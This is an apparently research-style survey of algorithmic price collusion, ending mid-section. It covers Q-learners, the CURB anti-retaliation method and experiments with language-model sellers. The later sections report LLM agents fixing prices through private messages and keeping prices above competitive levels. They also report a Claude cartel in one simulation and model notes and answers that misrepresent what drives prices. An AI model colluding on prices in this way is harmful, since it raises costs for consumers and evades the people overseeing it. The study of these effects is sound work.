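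In one study, researchers trained 500 pairs of Q-learners in a market with 15 possible prices. They then sorted the algorithms by how well each did against its training partner and against a rival that played the best reply to it. An owner chooses a category and the learning rate at which its algorithm will continue to adapt. The algorithm then plays 10,000 rounds against one it did not train with, which takes about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

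When both sellers had a cost of 1 per unit, in one equilibrium both owners chose algorithms that had cooperated well in training but were easy to exploit, and gave them the highest learning rate for trained algorithms, 0.5. Fast learning made this choice viable because an algorithm that met an exploiter could quickly stop cooperating. Profits were about 70 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. In another equilibrium, where owners chose at random among three options, profits were about 50 per cent of the way.

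Collusion no longer persisted when one seller had a cost of 1 and the other 0.8. The low-cost seller chose an algorithm that competed, and the high-cost seller chose one that was hard to exploit. Calvano and colleagues had reported a figure of 75.9 per cent with a larger cost difference, but they gave both sellers the same learning settings. The contrast suggests that some simulated collusion depends on researchers choosing learning settings that owners would not choose.

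Trained algorithms with low starting estimates led to less collusion. Luo and colleagues interpret these low estimates as a belief that the rival is unlikely to cooperate. In this case, owners preferred algorithms that were hard to exploit, as they did when the period was shorter.

Two sellers that both used a UCB algorithm with a memory of the last round colluded more than Q-learners did. But when owners could instead choose a Q-learner with random starting estimates, it was the best reply to most of the UCB options. Two firms that both use UCB may therefore charge high prices, but either could have a reason to switch algorithms.

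### How rivals exploit cooperative designs

Luo and colleagues illustrate exploitation with three strategies that had each learned to cooperate with a partner in a prisoner's dilemma. A rival that always defects could exploit "always cooperate" and "win-stay, lose-shift", but not "tit-for-tat".

Whether win-stay, lose-shift deters a patient rival depends on the payoffs. Its single round of punishment is enough when R is 40 but not when R is 32. At 32, a rival gains by always charging the low price, and the seller using win-stay, lose-shift then averages 18.5, less than it would earn under full competition. Tit-for-tat deters a patient rival at either value of R.

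A rival can exploit a memoryless Q-learner more subtly. Suppose the Q-learner has α = 0.05 and δ = 0, has stopped exploring, and has payoff estimates of 40 for the high price and 25 for the low price. If the rival undercuts it in every second round, its estimate for the high price falls to about 26 and stays there. Because this is still above 25, the Q-learner keeps charging the high price. It earns 26 a round on average, while the rival earns 45. If the rival undercut it in every round, the Q-learner would soon switch to the low price.

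An owner can still earn more by being exploited than by competing. Foerster and colleagues' naive learners earned −1.54 against LOLA but −1.99 against each other, and the extorted seller in the earlier example earned 33.6 instead of 25. An owner whose software a rival is exploiting might therefore see its profits rise and have no obvious reason to replace the software.

### Training algorithms not to retaliate

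Sivachandran and Paleja have the opposite aim. Their method, called CURB, changes how algorithms learn so that they stop relying on threats. It compares how a seller behaves after its rival has undercut with how it behaves after its rival has cooperated. With two prices, the measure is simply the difference between the probabilities of charging the high price in the two cases. This gap is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for a seller that always charges the same price. CURB then replaces the seller's payoff during learning with

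payoff − λ × gap,

where λ sets the size of the penalty.

The main theorem covers equilibria in which any departure from an expected path of prices triggers a set punishment. By this theorem, if λ is large enough and two learners settle on such an equilibrium, neither would actually punish a departure. Both sellers could still charge the high price in every round, as long as neither would react to an undercut. Sivachandran and Paleja acknowledge this and do not claim that the penalty alone leads to competitive prices.

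The proof rules out retaliation on the grounds that a strategy without it would earn more after the penalty. This step is questionable because a Q-learner compares individual prices, not whole strategies. According to the proof, once a seller's strategy has settled, the penalty lowers the estimates for all its prices equally. Against a grim-trigger rival at δ = 0.9, for example, a grim-trigger seller values the high price at 400 and undercutting at 275. With λ = 200, these values become −1,600 and −1,725, so the seller still prefers the high price and has no new reason to change its strategy.

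The theorem also requires λ to be greater than the difference between the largest and smallest payoffs, which is 38 in the running example. In the simulations, λ ranged from 0.05 to 0.5 and profits were scaled to make the monopoly profit 1, so the results do not depend on the theorem.

In a market with two sellers and 15 prices, Q-learners earned 88 per cent of the possible gain from collusion without CURB, but less than 1 per cent with CURB at λ = 0.2. With three sellers, a similar result required λ = 0.5. CURB also substantially reduced collusion between neural networks.

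The penalty achieved only part of this reduction. CURB has a second component, which no theorem covers. Every 100 rounds, it gives each algorithm five invented experiences of undercutting a cooperative rival without retaliation. This had little effect on its own, and profits fell to the competitive level only when the researchers combined it with the penalty.

The guarantee does not help with cooperation that involves no threats. A memoryless seller cannot react to its rival's last price, so its true gap is always 0. CURB estimates the gap from the last 500 rounds, so two memoryless sellers whose prices rise and fall together could appear to retaliate. But the penalty would be nearly the same whichever price a seller charged in a given round, so it would do little to make undercutting more attractive.

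This limitation could matter even for algorithms with memory. Sivachandran and Paleja assume that colluding Q-learners rely on punishment, citing experiments by Calvano and colleagues. But Luo and colleagues found no credible threats between their trained algorithms, although many of them colluded.

The invented experiences may be more useful against seeming collusion. The memoryless sellers described earlier keep the high price only because neither has tried undercutting the other. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0, six invented experiences of earning 50 by undercutting would make them rate the low price above the high one and start to compete. Sivachandran and Paleja tested CURB only on algorithms that observe the last round's prices, so it is unknown whether CURB would work this way in practice.

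Owners would have little reason to install CURB voluntarily, because it would lower their profits if it worked. A regulator would therefore have to require it and check that firms had not switched it off.

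## How do language models play the game and set prices against each other?

Some language models cooperate in most rounds of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, while others rarely do. In simulated markets, groups of models often settle on prices above the competitive level within a few dozen rounds. So far, a model's play in the prisoner's dilemma has been a poor predictor of the prices it sets.

### What a language model brings to the game

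Developers train a language model to predict what comes next in a vast body of text, and then to follow instructions. To have one play the prisoner's dilemma, researchers describe the rules and past rounds in a written instruction, called a prompt, and ask for a move. Unlike a Q-learner, which starts with arbitrary estimates, a language model has usually been trained on text about the prisoner's dilemma, including tit-for-tat and advice about when to cooperate.

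A language model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed during play, so the model adapts only because the text it receives changes from round to round. In pricing experiments, that text often includes notes the model wrote in the previous round. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices as the only seller in a market. It found the most profitable price in all twelve runs when it was given its notes, and in six of twelve when it wasn't.

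Two prompts that describe the same payoffs in different words can also lead a language model to make different moves. Q-learning has no counterpart to this effect.

### Cooperation in the repeated game

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, studied GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in games with a fixed number of rounds. GPT-4 behaved like grim trigger, defecting in every round after the other player first defected. It played differently when the researchers told it more about the other player or asked it to predict that player's move before choosing its own. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2025, but OpenAI has since replaced all three models.

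In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models in tournaments against ten programmed strategies, with payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The prompt gave the probability of the match ending after each round as 10, 25 or 75 per cent, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. Grim trigger sustains cooperation only if the discount factor is at least (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5, so cooperation can be an equilibrium in the two longer games but not in the shortest. The table shows the percentage of cooperative moves.

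| Model | 10% chance of ending | 25% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81 | 80 | not tested |
| GPT-4o mini | 88 | 87 | 96 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63 | 47 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85 | 77 | 2 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly stopped cooperating when defection was in theory the better choice, while GPT-4o mini cooperated even more. Strategies that earned more than average multiplied between phases of the tournament. In the shortest game, GPT-4o mini had been eliminated by the third of five phases, and Gemini made up 16 of the 24 players at the end. GPT-4o mini's increase to 96 per cent cooperation may be partly an artefact of short matches, because about three quarters of all moves in that tournament were opening moves, made before a rival could have defected. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once.

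*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared people with several openly available models, both when partners were kept together and when they were shuffled. A player who will not meet the same partner again cannot punish a defection, so in theory, shuffling should have a large effect. People cooperated about half as often when partners changed, but the models mostly did not respond as people did. Qwen cooperated in every round either way, Gemma's rate of cooperation fell only from 93 to 88 per cent, and Phi's rose from 28 to 50 per cent.

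Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most games lasted ten rounds, a number given in the prompt. The prompt labelled the actions with neutral pairs of letters, such as J and F. The table shows the percentage of the time that three of the models cooperated.

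| Model | All rounds | After the rival cooperated | After the rival defected | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 93 | 5 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 78 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2 | 2 | 1 | under 3 |

GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time across four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and six other games, such as one in which players contribute to a common fund. The most capable models played only against programmed strategies, and only once for each combination of game and strategy, so small differences between their cooperation rates mean little.

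When the players know which round is last, the textbook prediction is constant defection, but this assumes that both players expect it. Against tit-for-tat, with the payoffs above, cooperating for ten rounds earns 30 points and defecting for ten rounds earns 14. Cooperating nine times and then defecting earns 32, the maximum. Gemini 3 Pro's pattern therefore scores well against a rival that reciprocates, and GPT-5 Nano's scores very poorly. Claude gives up 2 points by cooperating in the last round. Affonso suggests that Claude's training may have made cooperation a goal in itself, but concedes that Claude may not reason backwards from the last round.

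Cooperation also changes sharply from one model to the next. It fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to under 2 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Payne and Alloui-Cros had found OpenAI's models consistently more cooperative than Google's, but among the next generation of small models, Google's cooperated more. The developers have since released newer flagships than any in these studies, and the earlier rates give no basis for predicting how those would play.

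### How familiarity affects the results

A model that plays the prisoner's dilemma well may be recalling advice instead of working out what to do. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorised strategies were of little use in their tournaments, because the chance of the game ending varied and the models sometimes played each other. But textbooks say to cooperate when a game is likely to continue and defect when it is likely to end, so Gemini's fall to 2 per cent cooperation could reflect either reasoning or recall of that advice. The prompts also used the game's best-known payoffs and asked for a C or a D, which may have made the game easier to recognise.

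Affonso's neutral letters remove the most obvious clue to which game is being played, but the payoffs still make it easy to recognise. One of GPT-5 Nano's explanations described defection as the dominant strategy. A stronger test would present the same incentives in an unfamiliar story. Affonso planned versions with different cover stories but did not run them at scale.

A model's familiarity with the prisoner's dilemma seriously weakens the claim that it discovered a strategy by itself. This familiarity matters less for predicting how the model would act for a seller, because the model would have the same training. But a seller's prompt would contain costs and past prices rather than a payoff table, so the model might not draw on the same advice about the game.

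### Two sellers using the same model

Fish and colleagues put two copies of GPT-4 in the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learners. Each copy set a price in each of 300 rounds. Its input included its cost, its own sales and profits and both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, but not the demand formula. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of the rival being a program. With a cost of 1, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92.

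The researchers compared two prompts that differed in only a few lines. One repeated that the model should not undermine profitability, and the other reminded it that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. In 21 runs with each prompt, prices ended above the competitive level. They averaged 1.69 with the undercutting prompt. With the profit prompt they were clearly higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level.

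When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more, it answered yes 20 times out of 20 under either prompt, so the reminder gave it no new information. The extra line seems instead to have changed what the model attended to. A merchant could easily write either version of the prompt without thinking about competition.

An instruction to prefer earlier profits should weaken collusion, as a lower discount factor does. When Fish and colleagues added this instruction to the prompt about undercutting, the average price stayed at 1.69, and GPT-4's plans became 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. Mentioning the future in the prompt may have made the model consider it more.

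The researchers repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the prompt that emphasised profit. The average price was 1.79, about 70 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, and average profits were 43 per cent of the way. GPT-4 was therefore not the only model to set high prices, although GPT-5.2 is also no longer OpenAI's newest model.

It is less clear whether this is collusion under the strategy definition. Fish and colleagues found that a seller's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, which they interpret as reward and punishment. But the average response was mild. With the prompt that emphasised profit, a rival's price cut of 0.10 lowered the seller's next price by about 0.01, and about half of that reduction remained a round later.

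Under the market's demand formula, if both sellers charge 1.80 and one drops to 1.70 for a single round, that seller's profit rises by about 9 per cent in that round. The rival's later price cuts cost it about 3 per cent of one round's profit in total, so undercutting is profitable even for a seller that values future profit as much as present profit. The average response could conceal a few harsh punishments, and forcing a price cut in the middle of a run would be a more direct test.

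### Four sellers using different models

Competing firms may well buy software built on different models. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, studied a version of the same market with four sellers, using cheap models from four developers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee switched their reasoning off or set it to the minimum, and ran each of eleven combinations of models 20 times, for 200 rounds per run. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

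The table covers the last 50 rounds. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those rounds. The gain from collusion is 0 per cent at the competitive profit and 100 per cent at the monopoly profit.

| Sellers | Average price | Gain from collusion (%) | Settled runs, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72 | 19 |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24 | 14 |
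| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 35 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −4 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | −11 | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2 | 5 |

The four GPT sellers earned less than they would have under competition because in 14 of the 20 runs their prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that too many customers stopped buying. A researcher who looked only at profits would mistake this for a competitive market.

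Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, in all 220 cases for each model. They lowered their prices for about 30 rounds, then almost stopped changing them. A seller that reprices every hour would reach that point in little more than a day, whereas many of the Q-learners described earlier would need years to settle.

Four copies of one model that open at the same price resemble the identical bandit algorithms of Douglas and colleagues, which charge high prices because they always move together. In four of the runs with only Gemini sellers, every seller stayed at 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. Similarity between sellers cannot fully explain collusion, though, because the combination of Gemini and Claude gained the most from it.

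Mixing models did not reliably lower prices or profits. The average gain was 31 per cent in mixed markets and 40 per cent in unmixed ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Lee attributes the variation mainly to opening prices. In markets that include Gemini, prices fall from a higher starting point and tend to stop at a higher level. The pattern is plausible, but none of the effects for individual pairs remains statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The strongest evidence that mixing reduces collusion comes from the market with one of each model.

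Once prices had settled, sellers showed little sign of punishing rivals who undercut them. After round 30, when a rival newly undercut a seller, Gemini sellers lowered their own price in the next round 22 per cent of the time and Claude sellers 18 per cent. Where Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. The DeepSeek sellers earned more, by 28 per cent of the full gain from collusion, and the Gemini sellers mostly did nothing to close the gap.

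Lee compares this with price leadership, in which one firm sets a high price and its followers profit by charging slightly less. Fish and colleagues saw something similar when they gave two copies of GPT-4 different prompts. The copy whose prompt included a reminder about undercutting charged less and earned more. Fish and colleagues also argue that language models are harder for competitors to exploit than Q-learners are. Gemini's losses to DeepSeek are evidence against that argument. The losses also suggest that much of this high pricing is seeming collusion.

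### What the written notes show about intent

Unlike Q-learners, language models write down plans and reasons, but this text may not explain the prices they set. To test whether it affects prices at all, Fish and colleagues returned to an early round of a finished run, replaced the seller's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had GPT-4 set the price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price rose by an average of 0.039, nearly a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The procedure also erased the seller's other notes, but that alone cannot explain changes in both directions.

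GPT-4's plans therefore influenced its prices. The experiment is weaker evidence of why prices were high to begin with, because only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned a price war. Fish and colleagues answer that the inserted warning had less effect under the prompt that emphasised profit, which may mean the model was already avoiding price wars without writing about them. That is possible, but then the written plans leave out part of what determines the price. Also, a model that acts on a plan researchers insert is following an instruction, which doesn't show that it has an aim.

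Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the models' reasoning helped determine their moves in the prisoner's dilemma. They used two language models to classify a tenth of the almost 32,000 explanations by whether each mentioned the time horizon or the opponent's likely strategy. Although this shows which explanations go with which moves, it cannot rule out that a model would have made the same move with a different justification.

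Lee's word counts show that the models' vocabulary can be misleading. DeepSeek's notes mentioned collusion most often, in 34 per cent of rounds, but the market with four DeepSeek sellers had the lowest average price of the four single-model markets. The all-GPT market had the highest average price, although GPT's notes mentioned collusion in only 0.1 per cent of rounds. The Gemini sellers stuck at 3.00 described their ruinous price as a stable cooperative equilibrium. The counts do not distinguish plans to collude from comments on rivals' behaviour, and Lee does not treat them as evidence of motive.

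A model's answer to a direct question is no more reliable. In October 2024, GPT-4 replied that it would not help a merchant collude, although copies of GPT-4 had already kept prices high in the experiments. (Who is liable for such prices is a separate matter.)

### Sellers that can send messages

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game among three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". The agreement was explicit, so there is no need to infer it from prices or hidden motives.

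When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the evidence is much weaker. Sellers with the same costs can also match prices under full competition, and Anthropic does not report how high these prices were. It also observes that copies of a model tend to act alike, which could partly explain the matching prices. In a programming task, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for a code branch.

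Fish and colleagues cite a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which sellers also used messages to collude. Tangermann reports in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* that Claude formed a price cartel there. The prompt included an instruction to maximise profits "at all costs", so this is weak evidence of how a model would behave under an ordinary prompt.

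Models may also divide a market without exchanging messages. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on an experiment in which firms run by language models chose how much of several products to make and came to specialise in different ones. Firms with different costs have some reason to specialise even when they compete, so specialisation is more ambiguous evidence of collusion than a high price.

According to Lee, the later study found that forbidding collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, but an external enforcement system did. In the experiments by Fish and colleagues, however, adding one line to the prompt about selling more at lower prices had reduced GPT-4's prices. The games and models differ, but describing a profitable alternative may work better than forbidding collusion, because the model may not classify its own behaviour as collusion.

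### Does the game predict the prices?

Two of Lee's models also appear in Affonso's study, which allows a rough comparison. Four GPT-5 Nano sellers had the highest average price in Lee's experiment, although the model cooperated less than any other in Affonso's games, at 1.5 per cent, which might suggest that it would undercut its rivals. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39 per cent of the time in the games, but four Claude sellers captured 79 per cent of the gain from collusion.

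Two models are too few to establish a general rule, and Lee's restrictions on reasoning may explain some of the difference. But Anthropic reports a similar mismatch. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, its agents all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. In the pricing game, communication led them to agree on minimum prices almost immediately.

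The tasks require different skills. A prompt for the prisoner's dilemma gives the payoff for each action, so a model can identify defection as the dominant action. In Lee's market, the model has to infer from past sales how customers respond, and no price is labelled "defect". GPT-5 Nano's notes contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay close to rivals' prices. In a game with two actions, that rule would mean copying a rival's last move, as tit-for-tat does. But in Affonso's games, GPT-5 Nano cooperated after only 2 per cent of its rivals' cooperative moves.

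## Do the results survive when firms choose among many prices?

Q-learners that remember the last round still reach high prices when they can choose among 15 prices or even 100. Prices also stay high, though less so, with more firms, unequal costs or noisy demand. Researchers disagree about whether punishment keeps them high. The finding that low regret rules out lasting cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma does not carry over, because with many prices a low-regret algorithm can help to keep prices high.

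### What two prices leave out

den Boer and colleagues cut the market from the 2020 pricing experiment by Calvano and colleagues down to two prices. This is the two-seller market that Fish and colleagues later used for GPT-4, with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. If the sellers can charge only those two prices, they face a prisoner's dilemma with T = 0.368, R = 0.338, P = 0.223 and S = 0.118, and grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price if δ is at least 0.21.

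The two-price version understates the gain from undercutting because it leaves out the prices in between. Against a rival charging 1.92, the most profitable price is about 1.66, which earns 0.412, compared with 0.368 at the lower of the two prices. When firms can choose this price, the minimum discount factor at which grim trigger sustains cooperation rises to about 0.39.

Impatient sellers can, however, collude at a price below the monopoly price. If both charge 1.60, undercutting gains a seller at most 0.005, so grim trigger can sustain that price with a δ of about 0.1. Collusion should therefore weaken gradually as δ falls, whereas with only two prices sellers collude either fully or not at all.

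With many prices, the sellers also have to settle on one of several high prices without communicating, which should make collusion harder. They can also undercut each other by small amounts. With 15 prices, a cut of one step from the monopoly price raises a seller's profit by about 5 per cent and lowers its rival's by about 6 per cent. In the two-price version, the only possible undercut lowers the rival's profit by 65 per cent. If demand is noisy, a rival could easily miss the small cut, which should make punishment less reliable.

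The other omissions should also work against collusion. With more firms, each gets a smaller share of the collusive profit, and an undercutter has more rivals to take customers from. Sellers with unequal costs prefer different prices. A new entrant has not learned the incumbents' habits and may undercut them.

### Two founding experiments

Calvano and colleagues gave each Q-learner 15 prices, from 1.43 to 1.97, and a memory of the last round. Each algorithm had 3,375 estimates to learn, compared with eight in the prisoner's dilemma. The discount factor was 0.95, and exploration faded over time. The researchers ran 1,000 pairs of algorithms at each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, and stopped a run when neither algorithm's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds.

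Sellers ended with 70 to 90 per cent of the gain from collusion, measured as before, depending on the combination. The average was 85 per cent in the combination that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely. Almost two thirds of the pairs in that combination settled on constant prices, and the rest repeated a cycle of prices.

The researchers then forced one seller to cut its price for a single round, and the rival cut its price in response. Sellers that had settled at 1.78, for example, cut to about 1.54. Prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. As in the same economists' work on the prisoner's dilemma, the algorithms did not use grim trigger.

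High prices mostly disappeared when punishment was impossible or hardly mattered. Sellers without memory, which could not punish a rival's price cut, earned only slightly more than the coarse price grid could explain. As the discount factor δ fell, so that future profits counted for less, the gain from collusion declined smoothly, to 16 per cent at δ = 0.35.

Calvano and colleagues also added most of the missing features, one at a time.

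| Change | Gain from collusion (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| Three firms | 64 |
| Four firms | 56 |
| One seller's cost cut from 1 to 0.5 | 76 |
| One seller's cost cut from 1 to 0.25 | 71 |
| Small random changes in demand | 80 |
| Larger random changes in demand | 70 |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | under 60 |
| 100 possible prices | 70 |

Every change reduced collusion, as expected, but none eliminated it. Part of the decline came from poorer learning. With four firms, each algorithm must learn more than 750,000 estimates, but the researchers did not increase exploration to match. When they increased it for three firms, the profit gain rose from 64 to about 75 per cent. Random entry weakened punishment most, and undercutting became profitable in a sizeable share of cases. The researchers did not test these changes in combination, though a real market could have several at once.

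The effect of a finer price grid is less certain. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained pairs of algorithms for a fixed two million rounds. The average price was 64 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level with 15 prices, but only 24 per cent with 100. Two sellers charging the lower average price would get about 37 per cent of the gain from collusion, well below the 70 per cent in the table. The difference may come from the training, since Calvano and colleagues trained each pair until its strategies were stable.

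Sellers may also see demand change before they set their prices. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) finds that Q-learners with an intermediate discount factor charge less when demand is high, which reduces the temptation to undercut. With only two prices available, they would have to either keep the high price or drop all the way to the low one.

The other founding experiment appears in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2018), which the *RAND Journal of Economics* published in 2021. Klein had two Q-learners take turns setting prices for identical products, so each could respond to its rival's current price. The cheaper seller served the whole market. At the joint monopoly price, each seller would earn 0.125 a round. With seven possible prices, Klein's competitive benchmark was 0.061, about half of that, because sellers who take turns do not push prices all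 the way down to cost.

With few prices to choose from, the pairs often settled on high prices, and when one algorithm was forced to undercut, the other punished it. With more prices, they increasingly fell into cycles in which they undercut each other step by step until one jumped back to a high price. Average prices stayed above the competitive level, but the cycles were generally not equilibria. The prisoner's dilemma cannot produce these cycles because sellers with only two prices cannot undercut each other gradually. *Collusion and Artificial Intelligence* added random costs to Klein's model. Both the steady high prices and the cycles survived modest cost uncertainty, but only price wars remained when the uncertainty was large.

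### Does punishment keep the prices high?

Calvano and colleagues offer two more pieces of evidence that the algorithms sustain high prices by punishing price cuts. When one seller was forced to cut its price slightly, both sellers then lowered their prices even further before returning to the old level. Sellers that were merely drifting back to their usual prices would have no obvious reason to move further away first. Punishment was also harsher in settings where the algorithms earned more, with a correlation of 0.76.

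The further price cuts are weaker evidence than they seem. Calvano and colleagues found that the learned strategies set fairly competitive prices after almost any combination of prices other than the pair's usual one. Even a tiny disturbance could therefore cause a large price drop, whether or not that drop deters undercutting.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and reproduced the high prices and the response to a forced cut. A one-round undercut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. They then switched learning off and looked for evidence of punishment.

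The researchers first created untrained pairs with random estimates. These pairs returned to their earlier prices in 70 per cent of trials, while trained pairs did so in 99 per cent, and faster. The researchers also matched trained sellers with a grim-trigger rival, starting from a cooperative price. Within four rounds, 77 per cent of the sellers undercut it, and they never went back to cooperating. This shows that they had not learned to respect threats in general, though they could still have learned to respect the particular responses of their training partners.

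The more serious problem is that, as noted earlier, sellers could have earned 17.5 per cent more on average with the best available plan. In only one of the 1,024 pairs was each strategy a best response to the other. Calvano and colleagues had found mutual best responses in about half of their pairs, with an average missed profit of only 0.2 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the earlier calculation let a seller change its price once and then return to its learned strategy, while theirs let it keep deviating. Calvano and colleagues describe their calculation ambiguously. In their formula, the seller chooses the best price in every later round, but they also say that the formula gives linear equations, which is true only if the later prices are already fixed.

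Longer training probably explains some of the difference. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs until their strategies were stable, the average missed profit fell to 10.4 per cent. That is still far from zero, although five pairs are a small sample. These results suggest that the algorithms can deter a brief undercut but that a well-planned one is still profitable.

Imperfect learning also occurs with only two prices, where researchers can check every strategy. In the two-price version by den Boer and colleagues, 41 per cent of 1,000 pairs ended with both sellers playing win-stay, lose-shift. About 2 per cent ended in grim trigger and 4 per cent in always defect. The other 53 per cent ended in strategies that were not equilibria, though some of these may have kept prices high.

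Abada and Lambin (2020) studied Q-learners in a market modelled on energy trading, where sellers could store what they bought, and found that prices ended above the competitive level. According to den Boer and colleagues, Abada and Lambin attribute such "seemingly collusive" outcomes partly to insufficient exploration and doubt that a one-round price cut can reveal punishment. Bichler and colleagues describe a later study by Abada and other co-authors in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude.

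This appears to conflict with experiments in which more exploration helped patient algorithms collude. Memory probably explains the difference. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues point out in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) that the algorithms in both of Abada's studies remembered too little to carry out threats. More exploration can end seeming collusion between such algorithms, but it also gives algorithms with a memory more chances to learn how rivals respond.

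In *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious*, Calvano and colleagues reply to a related criticism by Asker and his co-authors, whose algorithms explored only because their starting estimates were too high. Calvano and colleagues call this exploration mechanical and argue that algorithms exploring at random learn genuine collusion. This argument does not answer Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, whose algorithms did explore at random.

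### How long would collusion take to learn?

The algorithms that Calvano and colleagues tested needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle when the settings were in the middle of the tested range. That is 97 years if prices change every hour, or about 19 months if they change every minute. Profits began to rise well before the algorithms settled, but the early gains were modest.

den Boer and colleagues give two reasons for the slow learning. No collusive strategy can be an equilibrium while the sellers are still choosing mostly at random. In their two-price version, win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium only after about 12,300 rounds, when ε has fallen below 0.29. The sellers must then happen to raise their prices together, often several times. Making exploration fade faster shortens the wait but also prevents much of the collusion. The share of pairs that learned win-stay, lose-shift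 or grim trigger fell from 46 to 16 per cent when exploration faded ten times as fast, and to 1 per cent when it faded a hundred times as fast.

In the journal version, den Boer and colleagues conclude that Q-learners can learn collusive equilibria, but too slowly to matter for the firm's objective. At a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, a profit 100 rounds away is worth 0.6 per cent of the same profit today, so a firm would not care about collusion that begins after 12,000 rounds. But that discount factor is unrealistic for a firm that changes prices often. Frick calculates that even a δ of 0.99 per half hour would make profits a year away almost worthless. For a more patient firm, the delay matters because the market may change before the algorithms finish learning.

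Calvano and colleagues suggest that firms could train their algorithms in advance. But when the researchers paired their trained algorithms with new partners, the gain from collusion fell from 85 to about 20 per cent. Once the algorithms could learn again, they regained most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. That still took tens of thousands of rounds, or several years if prices change hourly.

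In a version with 20 prices, Eschenbaum and colleagues found that prices fell to the competitive level on average when trained algorithms were given new partners and learning was turned off. They attribute this to overfitting, meaning each algorithm had adapted too closely to its training partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same weakness even between sellers whose original pairs had settled on the same price. Two such sellers would keep that price if they started from it, but they generally could not return to it from other prices. Training in advance would therefore help most if a firm could simulate its actual rival's software.

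Frick's *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* addresses the delay with a newer algorithm called soft actor-critic. The algorithm uses neural networks, so what it learns about one price also changes its estimates for similar prices. It can choose any price within a range and explore less when one price is clearly best. In the market used by Calvano and colleagues, these algorithms could learn to collude within 50,000 rounds, or about six years of hourly prices.

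The price increases were smaller, however. The average gain from collusion was about 30 per cent with two firms and 25 per cent with three. Frick estimates that two sellers choosing prices at random would get 40 per cent. Undercutting for one round was unprofitable in 41 per cent of cases after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to the competitive level, and in 36 per cent at the end of training. An unprofitable undercut therefore does not by itself show that punishment is keeping prices high. The stronger evidence is that, in the cases where undercutting was unprofitable at the end of training, sellers punished an undercut for one round and then gradually returned to higher prices.

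Frick also reports that a different algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, gained more than 80 per cent in about 5,000 rounds, or seven months of hourly prices. It charged high prices whatever its rival did. The algorithm that reached high prices fastest in these simulations therefore only seemed to collude, and a rival could exploit it.

### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that a low-regret algorithm can lead to high prices when there are many to choose from.

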